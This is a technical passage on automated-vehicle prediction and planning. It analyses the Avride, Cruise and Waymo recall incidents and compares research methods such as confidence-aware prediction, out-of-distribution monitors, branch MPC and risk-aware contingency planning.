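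The main reason for caution is that the simulated drivers followed fixed rules and responded predictably to the probes, so every probe was informative. A real driver may be looking elsewhere and miss the probe. That driver will seem aggressive, and the ego vehicle will wait unnecessarily. It is more dangerous when a driver slows for another reason, such as a bus stop, and the planner mistakes this for yielding.

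A probe also creates some of the risk it is meant to resolve, because it moves the ego vehicle closer to the other car when the planner has the least information about that car's driver. It may also startle people. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian crashes in which human drivers rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57% of cases, often because it had done something they didn't expect. The limit on the worst five futures helps only if the dangerous response is among the 100 the planner simulates.

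Even with cooperative simulated drivers, 20 of the 500 merges and 30 of the 500 crossings failed. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in dense, very fast traffic the probes sometimes didn't reveal that a driver was aggressive. The planner then committed to an unsafe path based on a wrong estimate of the driver, and some of these runs ended in crashes.

Speed probably determines how useful a probe is on the road. A car at 2 mph can stop almost at once, so it can show its intended move and still withdraw, provided that it stops short of the other vehicle's path. At motorway speed, a sideways movement large enough for others to notice takes longer to undo, and the other driver has less time to respond.

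### Avride's lane changes

The crashes that led to Avride's 2026 recall resemble the Google car's collision with the bus, but Avride, unlike Google, hasn't said what its software expected the other vehicles to do. In one crash report, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a stationary work truck was blocking an Avride vehicle's lane. The Avride vehicle signalled, moved left and touched a pickup driving straight in the next lane. It isn't public whether this crash was among those that led to the recall.

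NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26003, on 6 May 2026. At that time, the agency counted 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, which led to one alleged minor injury. Avride wrote in its recall filing, 26E-059, that the agency had cited 21 incidents reported between December 2025 and April 2026. Neither document explains the difference.

The crashes also vary in kind. The Next Web reported that the injury occurred when a vehicle clipped the open door of a parked pickup, and that another struck a dumpster. Neither crash involved another driver who might have yielded. A third vehicle turned into a van during a lane change, which could have involved a forecast that the van's driver would yield.

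Avride's filing doesn't mention prediction, and several faults would fit its phrase about inaccurate manoeuvres made "with high confidence". The software may have missed the other vehicle or wrongly predicted that it would make room, as the Google car's software did with the bus. Or it may have predicted the other vehicle's movement correctly but misjudged the automated vehicle's own path or the space it needed. The recall is evidence that automated vehicles still merge without yielding, but it doesn't establish that prediction failed.

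Human supervision failed differently here than in Mountain View. Every Avride vehicle had an operator in the driver's seat, but the company found that the sideways movements could begin too suddenly for the operator to prevent a collision. Between January and March 2026, it released three software updates that restrict such movements, and it finished installing them on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. A later update, which had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August, warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre.

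## The articulated bus and the towed pickup, 2023: vehicles the model did not fit

In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus that was slowing down. In December, two Waymo robotaxis touched a pickup that a tow truck was pulling steadily along the road. Cruise's software was wrong about how the parts of a vehicle move together, and Waymo's was wrong about how the direction a vehicle points in relates to the direction it travels in. These errors were more basic than the one behind the Google car's collision with a bus, which depended on whether the bus driver would yield.

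### A bus with a joint in the middle

An articulated bus has two sections with a flexible joint between them. On 23 March 2023, one pulled out of a stop in San Francisco ahead of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed as recall 23E-029, the robotaxi first detected both sections, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. A few seconds later, the bus slowed. The software's forecast had the hidden front still moving forward and the rear following it, so the robotaxi braked too late.

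The robotaxi hit the bus at about 10 mph, damaging its own front fender but injuring nobody, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The company called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". It didn't publish the robotaxi's speed before braking. At 20 mph, a car needs about 9 metres to stop with firm braking and covers about the same distance in a second, so braking one second late doubles its stopping distance.

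Keeping hidden objects in the forecast is normally good practice, because a pedestrian who steps behind a parked van is still there. But the hidden front of the bus was attached to a rear section that the robotaxi could see. The joint lets a bus bend but not stretch, so if the rear is slowing, the front must be too. Judging by Cruise's description, the software worked out the rear's future from the predicted path of the front, but didn't use the measured slowing of the rear to correct its estimate of the front.

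A simpler model would probably have done better. According to the filing, one condition for the fault was that the robotaxi had seen both sections of the bus early on. A robotaxi that had never seen the front section would apparently have treated the rear as an ordinary vehicle and reacted when it slowed.

The recall covered 300 systems. Cruise updated all its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and determined that the fault would not recur. It also noted that it had driven more than a million driverless miles without another such collision. That figure overstates the evidence, because the fault arrived with a software release on 12 January, and only the miles driven in the ten weeks between the release and the crash could have exposed it.

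### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo robotaxi came up from behind in that lane, and the robotaxi's front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi touched the same pickup.

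Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), recall 24E-013, attributes both contacts to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. The pickup's rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle". This was presumably the front axle, since the pickup was being towed backwards, and its turned wheels would pull the trailing end to one side and hold it there. The pickup therefore stayed at an angle to the tow truck, which Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls a "persistent orientation mismatch".

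The word "persistent" matters, because an ordinary car on a dry road travels almost exactly where it points. Many predictors build this in with the *unicycle model*, which ties a vehicle's motion to its heading θ and speed v:

forward speed = v × cos θ, sideways speed = v × sin θ.

Suppose the pickup's body points 20° to the left of the road and the tow truck is travelling at 10 m/s. The model forecasts that the pickup will move 3.4 metres to the left, about the width of a lane, in the next second. A robotaxi behind it would predict that the lane will clear. A second later the pickup is still in that lane, and the model makes the same forecast.

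Waymo hasn't published the angle, the speed or the forecast, so this is only one possible explanation for the error. A learned predictor also receives the pickup's past track, which was presumably straight. But the track and the heading agree in nearly all recorded driving, so the network has few training examples from which to learn which is more reliable when they differ.

Both contacts happened at low relative speeds, with no riders aboard, no injuries and minor damage. The recall covered 444 systems. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December, nine days after the contacts, and finished on 12 January 2024. Like the earlier filings, these two contain no forecast probabilities or test results, and both companies left the field for the cause of the defect blank.

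### Why other manoeuvres would not have fixed the forecast

The modes in the mixture formula cover what a driver may decide to do, but not errors in the assumptions that turn each decision into a path. If every mode moves the pickup in the direction its body points, shifting probability from "straight on" to "turns left" only replaces one wrong path with another. A mode in which the driver steers right might pass close to the pickup's true position, but only by accident, and its path would then continue across the lane.

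The bus is a less clear-cut case. If the software had assigned a higher probability to the bus stopping, the robotaxi would have braked earlier, behind this bus and behind every other bus that pulled out. But that change would have compensated for the software's failure to use evidence it already had. The rear section was visibly slowing, and the software barely changed its forecast for it.

Waiting may not help either, though it usually resolves doubt about a driver's intention. When the model doesn't fit the vehicle, the uncertainty is epistemic, and new observations can make the forecast worse because the software has to interpret them using only the intentions in its model. If a pickup doesn't drift left as predicted, the software might infer that the driver keeps steering right.

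### The same error twice in a few minutes

If each human driver who came up behind the pickup had a 1% chance of hitting it, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that two given drivers would both hit it would be 1 in 10,000. The two robotaxis ran the same software, so once the first had hit the pickup, the second was likely to hit it too, unless it approached at a different speed or from a different position.

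Because both contacts involved the same tow truck, they count as one piece of evidence on whether such an encounter is "exceptionally rare", as Waymo called it, but as two on how dangerous the software was once it met such a load. Estimating that danger also requires knowing how many Waymo vehicles passed the pickup without touching it, and that figure is missing.

Shared software also spreads new faults. Cruise's January release put the bus error into its whole fleet, in a city where, by its own account, its vehicles met articulated buses every day. A single update can also remove a fault from every vehicle, and both companies fixed their faults this way. But an update takes days, and the second Waymo contact came within minutes of the first. Only a faster measure could have prevented it, such as warning nearby vehicles to keep away from that tow truck. Waymo described no such warning in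 its filing.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a predictor less certain when its model doesn't fit. The studies below did not test these methods on the bus or the pickup, so any statement about what the methods would have detected in those cases is inferred from how they work.

### Uncertainty about what kind of object it is

A perception system usually outputs a probability for each class of object, such as 70% car and 30% large vehicle. Most predictors receive only the most likely class. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that the class label changed for 2.1% of road users in the Lyft Level 5 driving dataset while the vehicle was observing them. Smoothing the labels over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of these changes.

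The predictor HAICU takes in the full list of class probabilities for each road user at every time step, along with the road user's position, speed and acceleration. It was trained on PUP, a set of recordings from Tokyo that includes unfiltered class probabilities. Three seconds ahead, its most likely path was off by 1.35 metres on average, against 1.52 for Trajectron++, the predictor it builds on. A version that received only the most likely class was off by 1.41 metres. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from other design changes, and the rest from using the full list of probabilities.

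To test whether better forecasts lead to better driving, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, gave the forecasts of HAICU and Trajectron++ to the same planner. The comparison also included a predictor that assumed every vehicle keeps its current velocity. For each mode and time step of a forecast, the planner draws an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability, enlarges it by the size of both vehicles, and stays outside it. Wider forecasts leave the planner less room.

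The researchers trained both learned predictors on PUP and ran a closed-loop test on nuPlan, a planning benchmark. In such a test, the planner acts on the forecasts and the simulator scores the resulting driving. These are the results with an eight-second horizon:

| Predictor | Average error, best of five paths | Progress relative to human driver | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
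| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 0.43 | 1.2 s | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 0.68 | 2.5 s | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 0.77 | 1.7 s | 0.72 |

HAICU had the least accurate paths but the best overall score. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for such a planner, the quality of the whole distribution matters more than the accuracy of the closest path. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is well outside the statistical error, but its lead over constant velocity is not.

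The result is weak evidence about class uncertainty itself, however, because nuPlan contains no class probabilities for HAICU to use. Shah and colleagues describe the class input as the only difference between the two predictors. But in the original design, Trajectron++ uses a unicycle model for vehicles, while HAICU lets every object move in any direction because the object's class is uncertain. That or another design difference may explain the better driving.

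The evidence on calibration is mixed too. HAICU gave the true paths a higher likelihood, but its calibration error on PUP was higher than Trajectron++'s at three seconds (0.20 against 0.16) and only slightly lower at eight seconds (0.14 against 0.16). When the researchers shrank HAICU's predicted covariances to a third, the driving score went from 0.73 to 0.77, a change within the statistical error. Multiplying them by five lowered it to 0.64. For Trajectron++, shrinking made little difference and the scores followed no clear trend.

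Class probabilities would probably not have helped with the bus, because Cruise's software had already recognised that the bus could bend. The error came from how the software used that information. Class probabilities might have helped a little with the pickup if the classifier had split its probability between a car and a large vehicle. But PUP has no class for a vehicle under tow, and a classifier can't give probability to a class that isn't on its list. It could easily have classified the pickup, correctly, as a pickup with complete confidence. HAICU's freedom to forecast sideways motion looks more useful here than its class probabilities.

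### Widening the forecast when motion contradicts it

A predictor can also check its model against what the other road user has just done. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying near a walking person. The drone's model assigns each possible action a value, which is high if the action takes the person directly towards a known goal. The probability of an action is

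P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / Σ exp(β × value of each possible action).

When β is large, the model predicts that the person will take the best action nearly every time, and when β is 0, it assigns every action the same probability. Economists and cognitive scientists interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the drone's confidence in its model and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation.

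The pickup can illustrate the principle. Suppose the software considers five directions of travel. If its model fits, the pickup follows the direction of its body with probability 90% and takes each of the others with probability 2.5%. If the model doesn't fit, each direction has 20%. The software starts out 90% confident in the model. After it sees the pickup travel in one of the unexpected directions, its confidence falls to 53%, and after a second such observation to 12%. Its forecast that the pickup will next follow its body drops from 83% to 29%, and the other directions share the rest. (As in the earlier examples, this treats successive observations as independent.)

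Fisac and colleagues tested the method with 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating β made little difference. When they stepped around a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the drone that updated β stayed farther from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the drone that updated β was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't.

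Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) made the calculation faster in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. For robots moving among several pedestrians, they simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and update the forecasts 125 times a second.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to cars, in a safety monitor that overrides the planner. The monitor computes the situations in which the automated car could no longer avoid a crash if the other driver did the worst thing possible. Guarding against every possible action makes a car very cautious, so the monitor ignores actions to which its model of the driver assigns a very low probability. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts,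 β falls and the monitor guards against more actions.

In simulated roundabout merges with a distracted driver who ignored the other car, a version without β collided in 25% of runs and the full version in none. When the driver followed the model, the full version's override rate was 4.7, compared with 23.3 for a monitor that always assumed the worst case. Each comparison used only about 20 simulated encounters.

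Such a monitor might have detected the error in the bus forecast, depending on which section of the bus it checked. The rear section was slowing when the forecast predicted it would keep moving, so checking the rear should have quickly lowered confidence in the forecast and made the robotaxi brake earlier. Checking the front would have shown no error, because the front was hidden and its estimated position came from the same forecast the monitor was supposed to test.

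The method has a subtler limit with the pickup, because Tian and colleagues use the unicycle model for the other car, so even their widest forecast moves it only in the direction it points. That forecast would leave out a vehicle travelling at an angle to its own body, though it would include a driver steering back to the right, which might be close enough to the truth to keep the robotaxi away. Lowering confidence in the model spreads probability over the motions it allows but can't add one it rules out. Fisac's pedestrian model didn't have this problem because it let people walk in any direction.

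A simpler check would compare the detailed forecast with a crude one that extends the recent motion of whatever the sensors can see. For the pickup, the crude forecast would have been nearly right. For the bus, it would at least have started from the rear section's falling speed. A large gap between the two forecasts is suspicious if it persists for several seconds, but a gap alone doesn't prove that the detailed forecast is wrong, since a car about to turn also departs from its recent track.

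### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Other methods try to detect when a scene differs from the training data, without identifying what is wrong with it. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) does this using movement the vehicle has already observed. Its detector takes the first half of a road user's observed track, forecasts the second half and compares the two. The size of the error was almost useless as a warning, so the detector instead measures how strongly the error would change the network's last layer if the network were trained on it. It treats a large value as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

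The researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On a dataset with new cities and weather, the detector reached 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. This is a clear improvement, but the detector is still unreliable. If both kinds of score follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the unfamiliar scenes also flags about 69% of the familiar ones. In a second test, with turns or fast driving removed from the training data, unfamiliar scenes often scored lower than familiar ones, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

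The detector did much better at anticipating crashes in a simple driving simulator. One second before impact, it distinguished crashes at junctions from safe runs with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the next best method.

The method would probably have missed both vehicles in the 2023 crashes. It uses positions and the surrounding scene, but not the direction a vehicle's body points. The towed pickup was moving steadily along a road, so the second half of its track was predictable from the first. A bus slowing down after leaving a stop isn't unusual either.

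Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, watch the predictor's own errors as the true paths emerge. They note that failures in unfamiliar scenes are often "silent", because the forecasts look plausible and the stated uncertainty doesn't rise. A single large error means little, since errors also jump in ordinary dense traffic. The monitor therefore compares the pattern of recent errors with the pattern on familiar data and keeps a running total:

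new total = max(0, old total + difference from the familiar pattern − allowance).

In familiar traffic the allowance keeps the total near zero. When the pattern changes permanently, the total climbs until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm. Guo and Su tested this on three driving datasets by shifting recorded tracks by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the forecast errors. The AUROC was 0.93 on motorways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic. The alarm came about 17 time steps after the change, or 1.7 seconds at ten steps a second, while comparable methods took 27 or more.

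The full error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later, which adds a further delay. That would probably have been too late in the bus case, because the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. The method suits the pickup case better, because the forecast would have been wrong in the same way for as long as a robotaxi followed the pickup. Waymo hasn't said how long the first robotaxi had the pickup in view. But even an alarm that came too late for the first robotaxi could have protected the second, if Waymo had passed it on in the few minutes between the two collisions.

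## Branching planners: keeping a safe plan for each possible manoeuvre

Even when a predictor assigns the right probabilities to the right modes, the planner still has to choose how to respond. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and a car is waiting at a driveway 45 metres ahead. The forecast gives an 80% chance that the car stays there and a 20% chance that it pulls out and blocks the lane. The planner can plan for the most likely mode, minimise the expected cost, find one path that is safe in every mode, or keep a separate plan for each mode.

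### What goes wrong with a single path

A planner that follows only the most likely mode treats the car as certain to stay, so the ego vehicle keeps its speed and relies on replanning. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) notes that this discards the forecast's other modes. The approach works if the forecast changes early enough, but the planner never checks that there would still be room to stop. Braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres. If "pulls out" becomes the most likely mode only after two seconds, 15 metres remain.

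The vehicle in the motorway cut-in example minimises expected cost. With the penalties used there, a 20% chance of a blocked lane is more than enough to make it brake, but it may wrongly carry on if the predictor gives the dangerous mode too low a probability.

A path that is safe in every mode does not depend on the probabilities. In this example it has to end before the driveway, and the smoothest such path brakes at 2.5 m/s² from the start, even though the car stays put four times out of five. In dense traffic there may be no path that is safe in every mode, so the vehicle stops moving, which roboticists call the "frozen robot" problem.

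A vehicle with a contingency planner keeps its speed for a while, with one plan for continuing and another for braking. Problems arise if the other driver's intention is still unclear when the vehicle has to choose between the two plans.

*Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2024) compared three of these approaches at a simulated junction, where a car with right of way would either turn off before reaching the ego vehicle's path or drive across it. The planner that used only the most likely mode had to make an emergency stop when the car crossed, because the turn had first been predicted as more likely. A planner with one path for the five most probable modes handled the crossing best but did worst when the car turned off, because it had spent so long preparing for a crossing. The contingency planner braked slightly, estimated that the car's intention would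 become clear within 0.8 seconds, and drove well in both cases.

### The optimisation problem

Model predictive control (MPC) computes the best controls for the next few seconds, carries out only the first of them, and then solves the problem again with new observations. *Branch MPC* does this for several futures at once. In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, the planner solves

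minimise Σₛ πₛ × Σₖ J(zₖ,ₛ, uₖ,ₛ),

where s is a branch, meaning one possible future, and k is a time step. The ego vehicle's state z includes its position, heading and speed. The controls u set how fast its acceleration and steering angle change. J is the cost of one step, which rises with slow progress, jerky control and distance from the route. The weight πₛ is usually the probability of that future. The solution has to meet four conditions:

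- Every branch starts from the vehicle's current state.
- Within a branch, each state follows from the previous state and controls, according to a model of how the vehicle moves.
- In every branch, the vehicle stays on the road, within its physical limits and clear of the other vehicles as they would move in that future.
- uₖ,ᵢ = uₖ,ⱼ for any two branches i and j and every step k up to the *branching time*. In other words, all branches share the same controls until then.

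The last condition is the *non-anticipatory constraint*. Without it, the solution for the driveway could accelerate in one branch and brake in the other from the first moment. The vehicle can't do both, and it can't yet determine which future it is in.

The mode probabilities appear only as weights in the cost function, so the collision constraints are just as strict in a branch with a probability of 1% as in one with 99%. An error in the probabilities can make the shared part of the plan slower or less comfortable, but it doesn't remove the plan for braking. This is the main advantage over minimising expected cost with a single path, and it applies only to modes that have a branch.

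The later the branches separate, the more cautious the planner is. If they share controls over the whole horizon, the planner produces a single path that avoids the other vehicle in every predicted mode. If they separate after the first step, the plan relies on identifying the other driver's intention almost at once.

### How long the branches can stay together

In the driveway example, the ego vehicle needs about 19 of the available 45 metres to stop. It can therefore travel about 26 metres before it has to choose, which takes 1.75 seconds at 15 m/s. This assumes the brakes act immediately. Every tenth of a second of delay uses up another 1.5 metres.

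| Speed | During the shared part | Braking afterwards | Longest shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | constant speed | 6 m/s² | 1.75 s |
| 15 m/s | constant speed | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s |
| 15 m/s | slows at 1 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2.3 s |
| 20 m/s | constant speed | 6 m/s² | 0.6 s |

Slowing down a little gives the vehicle another half second to observe the other car. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon the other driver's intention will become clear. The vehicle can keep its speed if that will happen within a second, but has to slow down now if it will take two.

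A planner with too short a branching time can still change branch later, because it replans several times a second. But each new plan assumes that the other driver's manoeuvre will be clear at the next step, so the car doesn't slow down. After 1.75 seconds it has to brake at the full 6 m/s². Bouzidi and colleagues saw this at their junction, where a version of the planner that always branched after the first step braked later and less comfortably. In 100 simulated motorway merges, estimating the branching time from the forecast raised the share of completed merges from 89% to 94%.

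### Choosing the branches and the branching time

The reachability-based planner of 2025, from the same research group, takes six modes for each road user from Motion Transformer and plans four seconds ahead. It merges modes that leave the ego vehicle with similar room to drive, because computing a branch for every mode would take too long and keeping only the most probable modes could drop a dangerous one.

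For each mode, the planner computes the positions and speeds that the ego vehicle could reach without a collision, given its limits on acceleration and braking. These positions form a *driving corridor*. There may be several corridors, such as one that passes ahead of the other car and one that stays behind it. The planner uses the largest and keeps the others as backups.

It then compares the corridors of different modes. At each time step, it divides the area two corridors share by the total area they cover, then multiplies these ratios across all steps. If the product is above a threshold, the two modes become one branch. The branch's corridor is the area common to both, and its weight is the sum of the two modes' probabilities. The test is strict, since over 41 time steps an overlap of 98% at every step gives a product of 0.44, and an overlap of 90% gives only 0.01. If the overlap is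 zero at any step, the product is zero and the modes don't merge.

Merging two modes leaves less room to manoeuvre, but a path inside the merged corridor is safe in both. If more branches remain than the planner can handle, however, it keeps the two or three with the highest total probability and drops the rest. It is therefore most likely to drop a rare manoeuvre that needs its own response.

To set the branching time, the planner estimates when the modes will be far enough apart to distinguish. It also works backwards through the corridors to find the latest moment when the vehicle can still reach all of them (1.75 seconds in the driveway example). In a simulated junction with 12 road users, the modes needed 1.7 seconds to separate, but the vehicle could keep both options open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the faster corridor with a more cautious backup that allowed it to wait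 longer, and the vehicle completed its turn. The planner that used only the most likely mode collided, and a planner with one path for four modes got stuck at the entrance.

The researchers also ran 100 random merges with three other cars. The simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed | Computing time |
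|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest mode | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s | 36 ms |
| One path for four modes | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s | 64 ms |
| Four likeliest modes, a branch for each | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.8 m/s | 233 ms |
| The 2024 planner, two branches | 92% | 6% | 2% | 7.6 m/s | 105 ms |
| Reachability-based, two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s | 64 ms |
| Reachability-based, three branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s | 99 ms |

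Planning for only one mode led to collisions, and using one path to avoid four modes led to abandoned merges. The difference between six collisions and none is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the branching planners are less certain, because a planner with no collisions in 100 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The 2024 planner completed 94% of merges in its own test and 92% in this one, which suggests how much results vary by chance. The saving in computing time is clearer. Adding a third branch barely helped, so the choice of branches seems to matter more than their number. The section on simulation compares the collision rates of branching and single-path planners on nuPlan.

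### RACP: a limit on risk and an updated belief

The collision constraints in these planners are all-or-nothing, but a forecast in the form of a bell curve never rules out any position entirely. A *chance constraint* deals with this by limiting the probability of a collision:

P(distance to the other vehicle ≤ safe distance) ≤ limit.

*RACP*, short for risk-aware contingency planning (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024), presents a planner built around a variant of this rule. The planner multiplies the collision probability at each moment by a severity that depends on the vehicles' relative speed and masses, and gives less weight to later moments. This weighted risk must stay below 5% throughout the plan.

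That limit is fairly loose. If severity runs from 0 to 1, a plan may contain a moment with a collision probability of 5% or more, compared with a braking threshold of 2% in the cut-in example. The limit also applies only to the plan's riskiest moment, not to its total risk. The vehicle replans before reaching most of these moments, so it can still avoid much of the predicted risk. The rule also depends on accurate collision probabilities, which the section on conformal prediction examines.

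RACP samples many candidates for the shared part of the plan and discards those whose risk across all modes together exceeds the limit. It then samples continuations for each mode and discards those that are too risky in that mode. It selects the remaining combination with the lowest expected cost. If no plan passes, it uses the least risky plan that the vehicle can physically drive.

The weights in that expected cost come from a belief about the other driver's mode, which RACP updates with Bayes' rule, as in the example of the approaching bus. The belief changes faster when the modes' predicted positions are further apart. In the driveway example, suppose the predictions are 1 metre apart after half a second, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the car is exactly where "pulls out" predicted. That observation is about 7.4 times as likely if the car is pulling out as if it isn't,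 so the belief that it is pulling out rises from 20% to 65%. If the predictions were only 25 centimetres apart, the belief would rise to just 22%. As this belief grows, the part of the plan shared by both branches shifts towards braking.

Mustafa and colleagues tested RACP in an overtaking manoeuvre with 30 starting positions. The other car could keep its speed, slow down or change lanes. The branches shared the first 1.2 seconds of a 3.2-second plan.

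| Planner | Time to overtake | Average speed | Smallest gap | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACP | 3.8 s | 17.1 m/s | 0.61 m | 0% |
| RACP without belief updates | 4.5 s | 16.7 m/s | 0.84 m | 0% |
| Earlier branch MPC | 4.7 s | 15.3 m/s | 0.82 m | 0% |
| Likeliest mode | 3.7 s | 17.6 m/s | 0.48 m | 2.74% |
| One path for all modes | did not complete it | 14.9 m/s | 1.20 m | 0% |

The RACP paper attributes the earlier branch MPC's slower result to its objective, which averages the cost over all branches and so makes the planner overreact to unlikely ones. But RACP also averages over its branches. The belief updates are a more likely explanation, because without them RACP took almost as long as the branch MPC. The collision rate of 2.74% can't be a share of 30 runs, so it is presumably a share of something else, such as time steps.

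At a T-junction with two other cars, RACP travelled 91 metres on average over 100 runs, compared with 83 for the planner that avoided all modes with one path. The planner that considered only the most likely mode covered 97 metres but had collisions. RACP travelled farther than the single-path planner because it delayed the decision to brake, but its peak acceleration or braking was higher, averaging 2.9 m/s² against 1.2, and it stopped closer to the other cars. The planners ranked the same in a third scenario, a left turn at an intersection.

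The other cars in these tests made only manoeuvres that RACP had planned for. The results therefore show how well RACP handles uncertainty about which of those manoeuvres a driver will make, but not what happens when a driver does something else.

### Shared roots and sampled futures

*CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes a shared root path that avoids every predicted mode until the branching time, then a branch for each mode. The root always lasts longer than the interval between two replans, so the vehicle drives only on stretches that the planner has checked against all modes. Any branch MPC whose branching time exceeds its replanning interval has the same property. This property doesn't ensure that the next planning problem will have a solution.

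CogDrive's published objective gives all branches equal weight, so the mode probabilities don't affect the trade-off between them. They do affect the search's starting point, which is a probability-weighted average of the ego vehicle's predicted paths. This average can lie between two sensible paths, as with the car forecast to end up on the pavement, and the planner then has to rely on its constraints to move it somewhere safe.

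Huang and colleagues provide more evidence for the predictor than for the planner. The predictor's miss rate on the Argoverse 2 dataset was 12.0%, compared with 12.6% for the best of the other models. They describe one planning test in detail, set at a simulated intersection. The ego vehicle slowed gently while an oncoming car's intention was unclear, then accelerated once the predictor gave a higher probability to the oncoming car yielding. The oncoming car's motion was replayed from a recording, so it couldn't have been yielding to the ego vehicle.

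*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a single path instead of branches. A diffusion model generates ten joint futures for the surrounding traffic, and the planner optimises the path against all of them. At each moment it checks, the planner penalises the average safety violation in the worst 10% of the futures (the conditional value at risk), which with ten samples is the violation in the worst one. This gives heavy weight to rare dangers that appear in the sample, but ten samples can easily miss one, as can the nine samples of the motorway diffusion predictor.

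In 100 closed-loop scenarios from Waymo's dataset, the vehicle avoided collisions and stayed on its route in 96%, compared with 67% for DIPP, a planner that uses a single forecast. On Argoverse 2, the vehicle did no better than DIPP, at 92% compared with 93%.

The sampled futures probably explain only a small part of the large gap on Waymo's data. The success rate was still 91% when Meng and colleagues replaced the learned forecasts with the assumption that other cars would keep their speed and rate of turn, but it fell to 66% when they removed the initial plan that the network supplies to the optimiser. The other cars again replayed recordings. Meng and colleagues list slow computation and a lack of variety among the sampled futures as remaining problems.

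### Manoeuvres that have no branch

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), stresses that the collision constraints protect the vehicle only in futures that the tree contains. If Cruise's software had no mode for a Prius going straight on, a branching planner would have had no plan for it either. If the software had the mode but gave it a low probability, a branching planner could have helped. Unless it had dropped the mode to save time, it would have begun the turn only with a safe continuation for each case.

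One response is to require every branch to end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, for example by stopping. Without this requirement, a branch can meet every constraint within the planning horizon and still lead to a crash a moment later. Over a four-second horizon, the braking branch at the driveway could slow at just under 2 m/s² and reach the blocked lane at the last step, still moving at 7.5 m/s. The requirement rules out such a path, but only for the futures included in the tree.

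For events outside the tree, Zheng and colleagues recommend adding a reactive safety layer, which monitors the traffic and overrides the planner when it detects a danger. This layer can respond to a manoeuvre that wasn't predicted if it has enough space, but at 15 m/s it can't stop the vehicle in time for a car that appears 10 metres ahead. Some fail-safe planners keep an emergency manoeuvre ready for every movement they treat as possible. According to the review, these planners usually assume that other drivers obey the traffic rules, so they don't prepare for a driver who runs a red light.

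A branch can also contain the right manoeuvre but misjudge how the other driver's behaviour depends on the ego vehicle. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes *non-reactive* branches, in which the other driver carries on much as before with some random variation, from *reactive* ones, which include a model of the driver's response. A planner using non-reactive branches may miss a chance to merge because no driver in them makes room. With reactive branches, it can repeat the Google car's mistake of expecting the bus to yield. In the RACP tests, the earlier branch MPC sometimes braked partway through its lane change and relied on the other car to yield.

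### Branching times based on a wrong forecast

Zheng and colleagues warn that a branching time fixed in advance can make a vehicle either too cautious or too slow to respond. Estimating it from the forecast helps, but then it inherits the forecast's errors. Bouzidi and colleagues measure how distinct two modes are with the Bhattacharyya distance. For two bell curves of equal width in one dimension, it is

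(difference between expected positions)² / (8 × standard deviation²).

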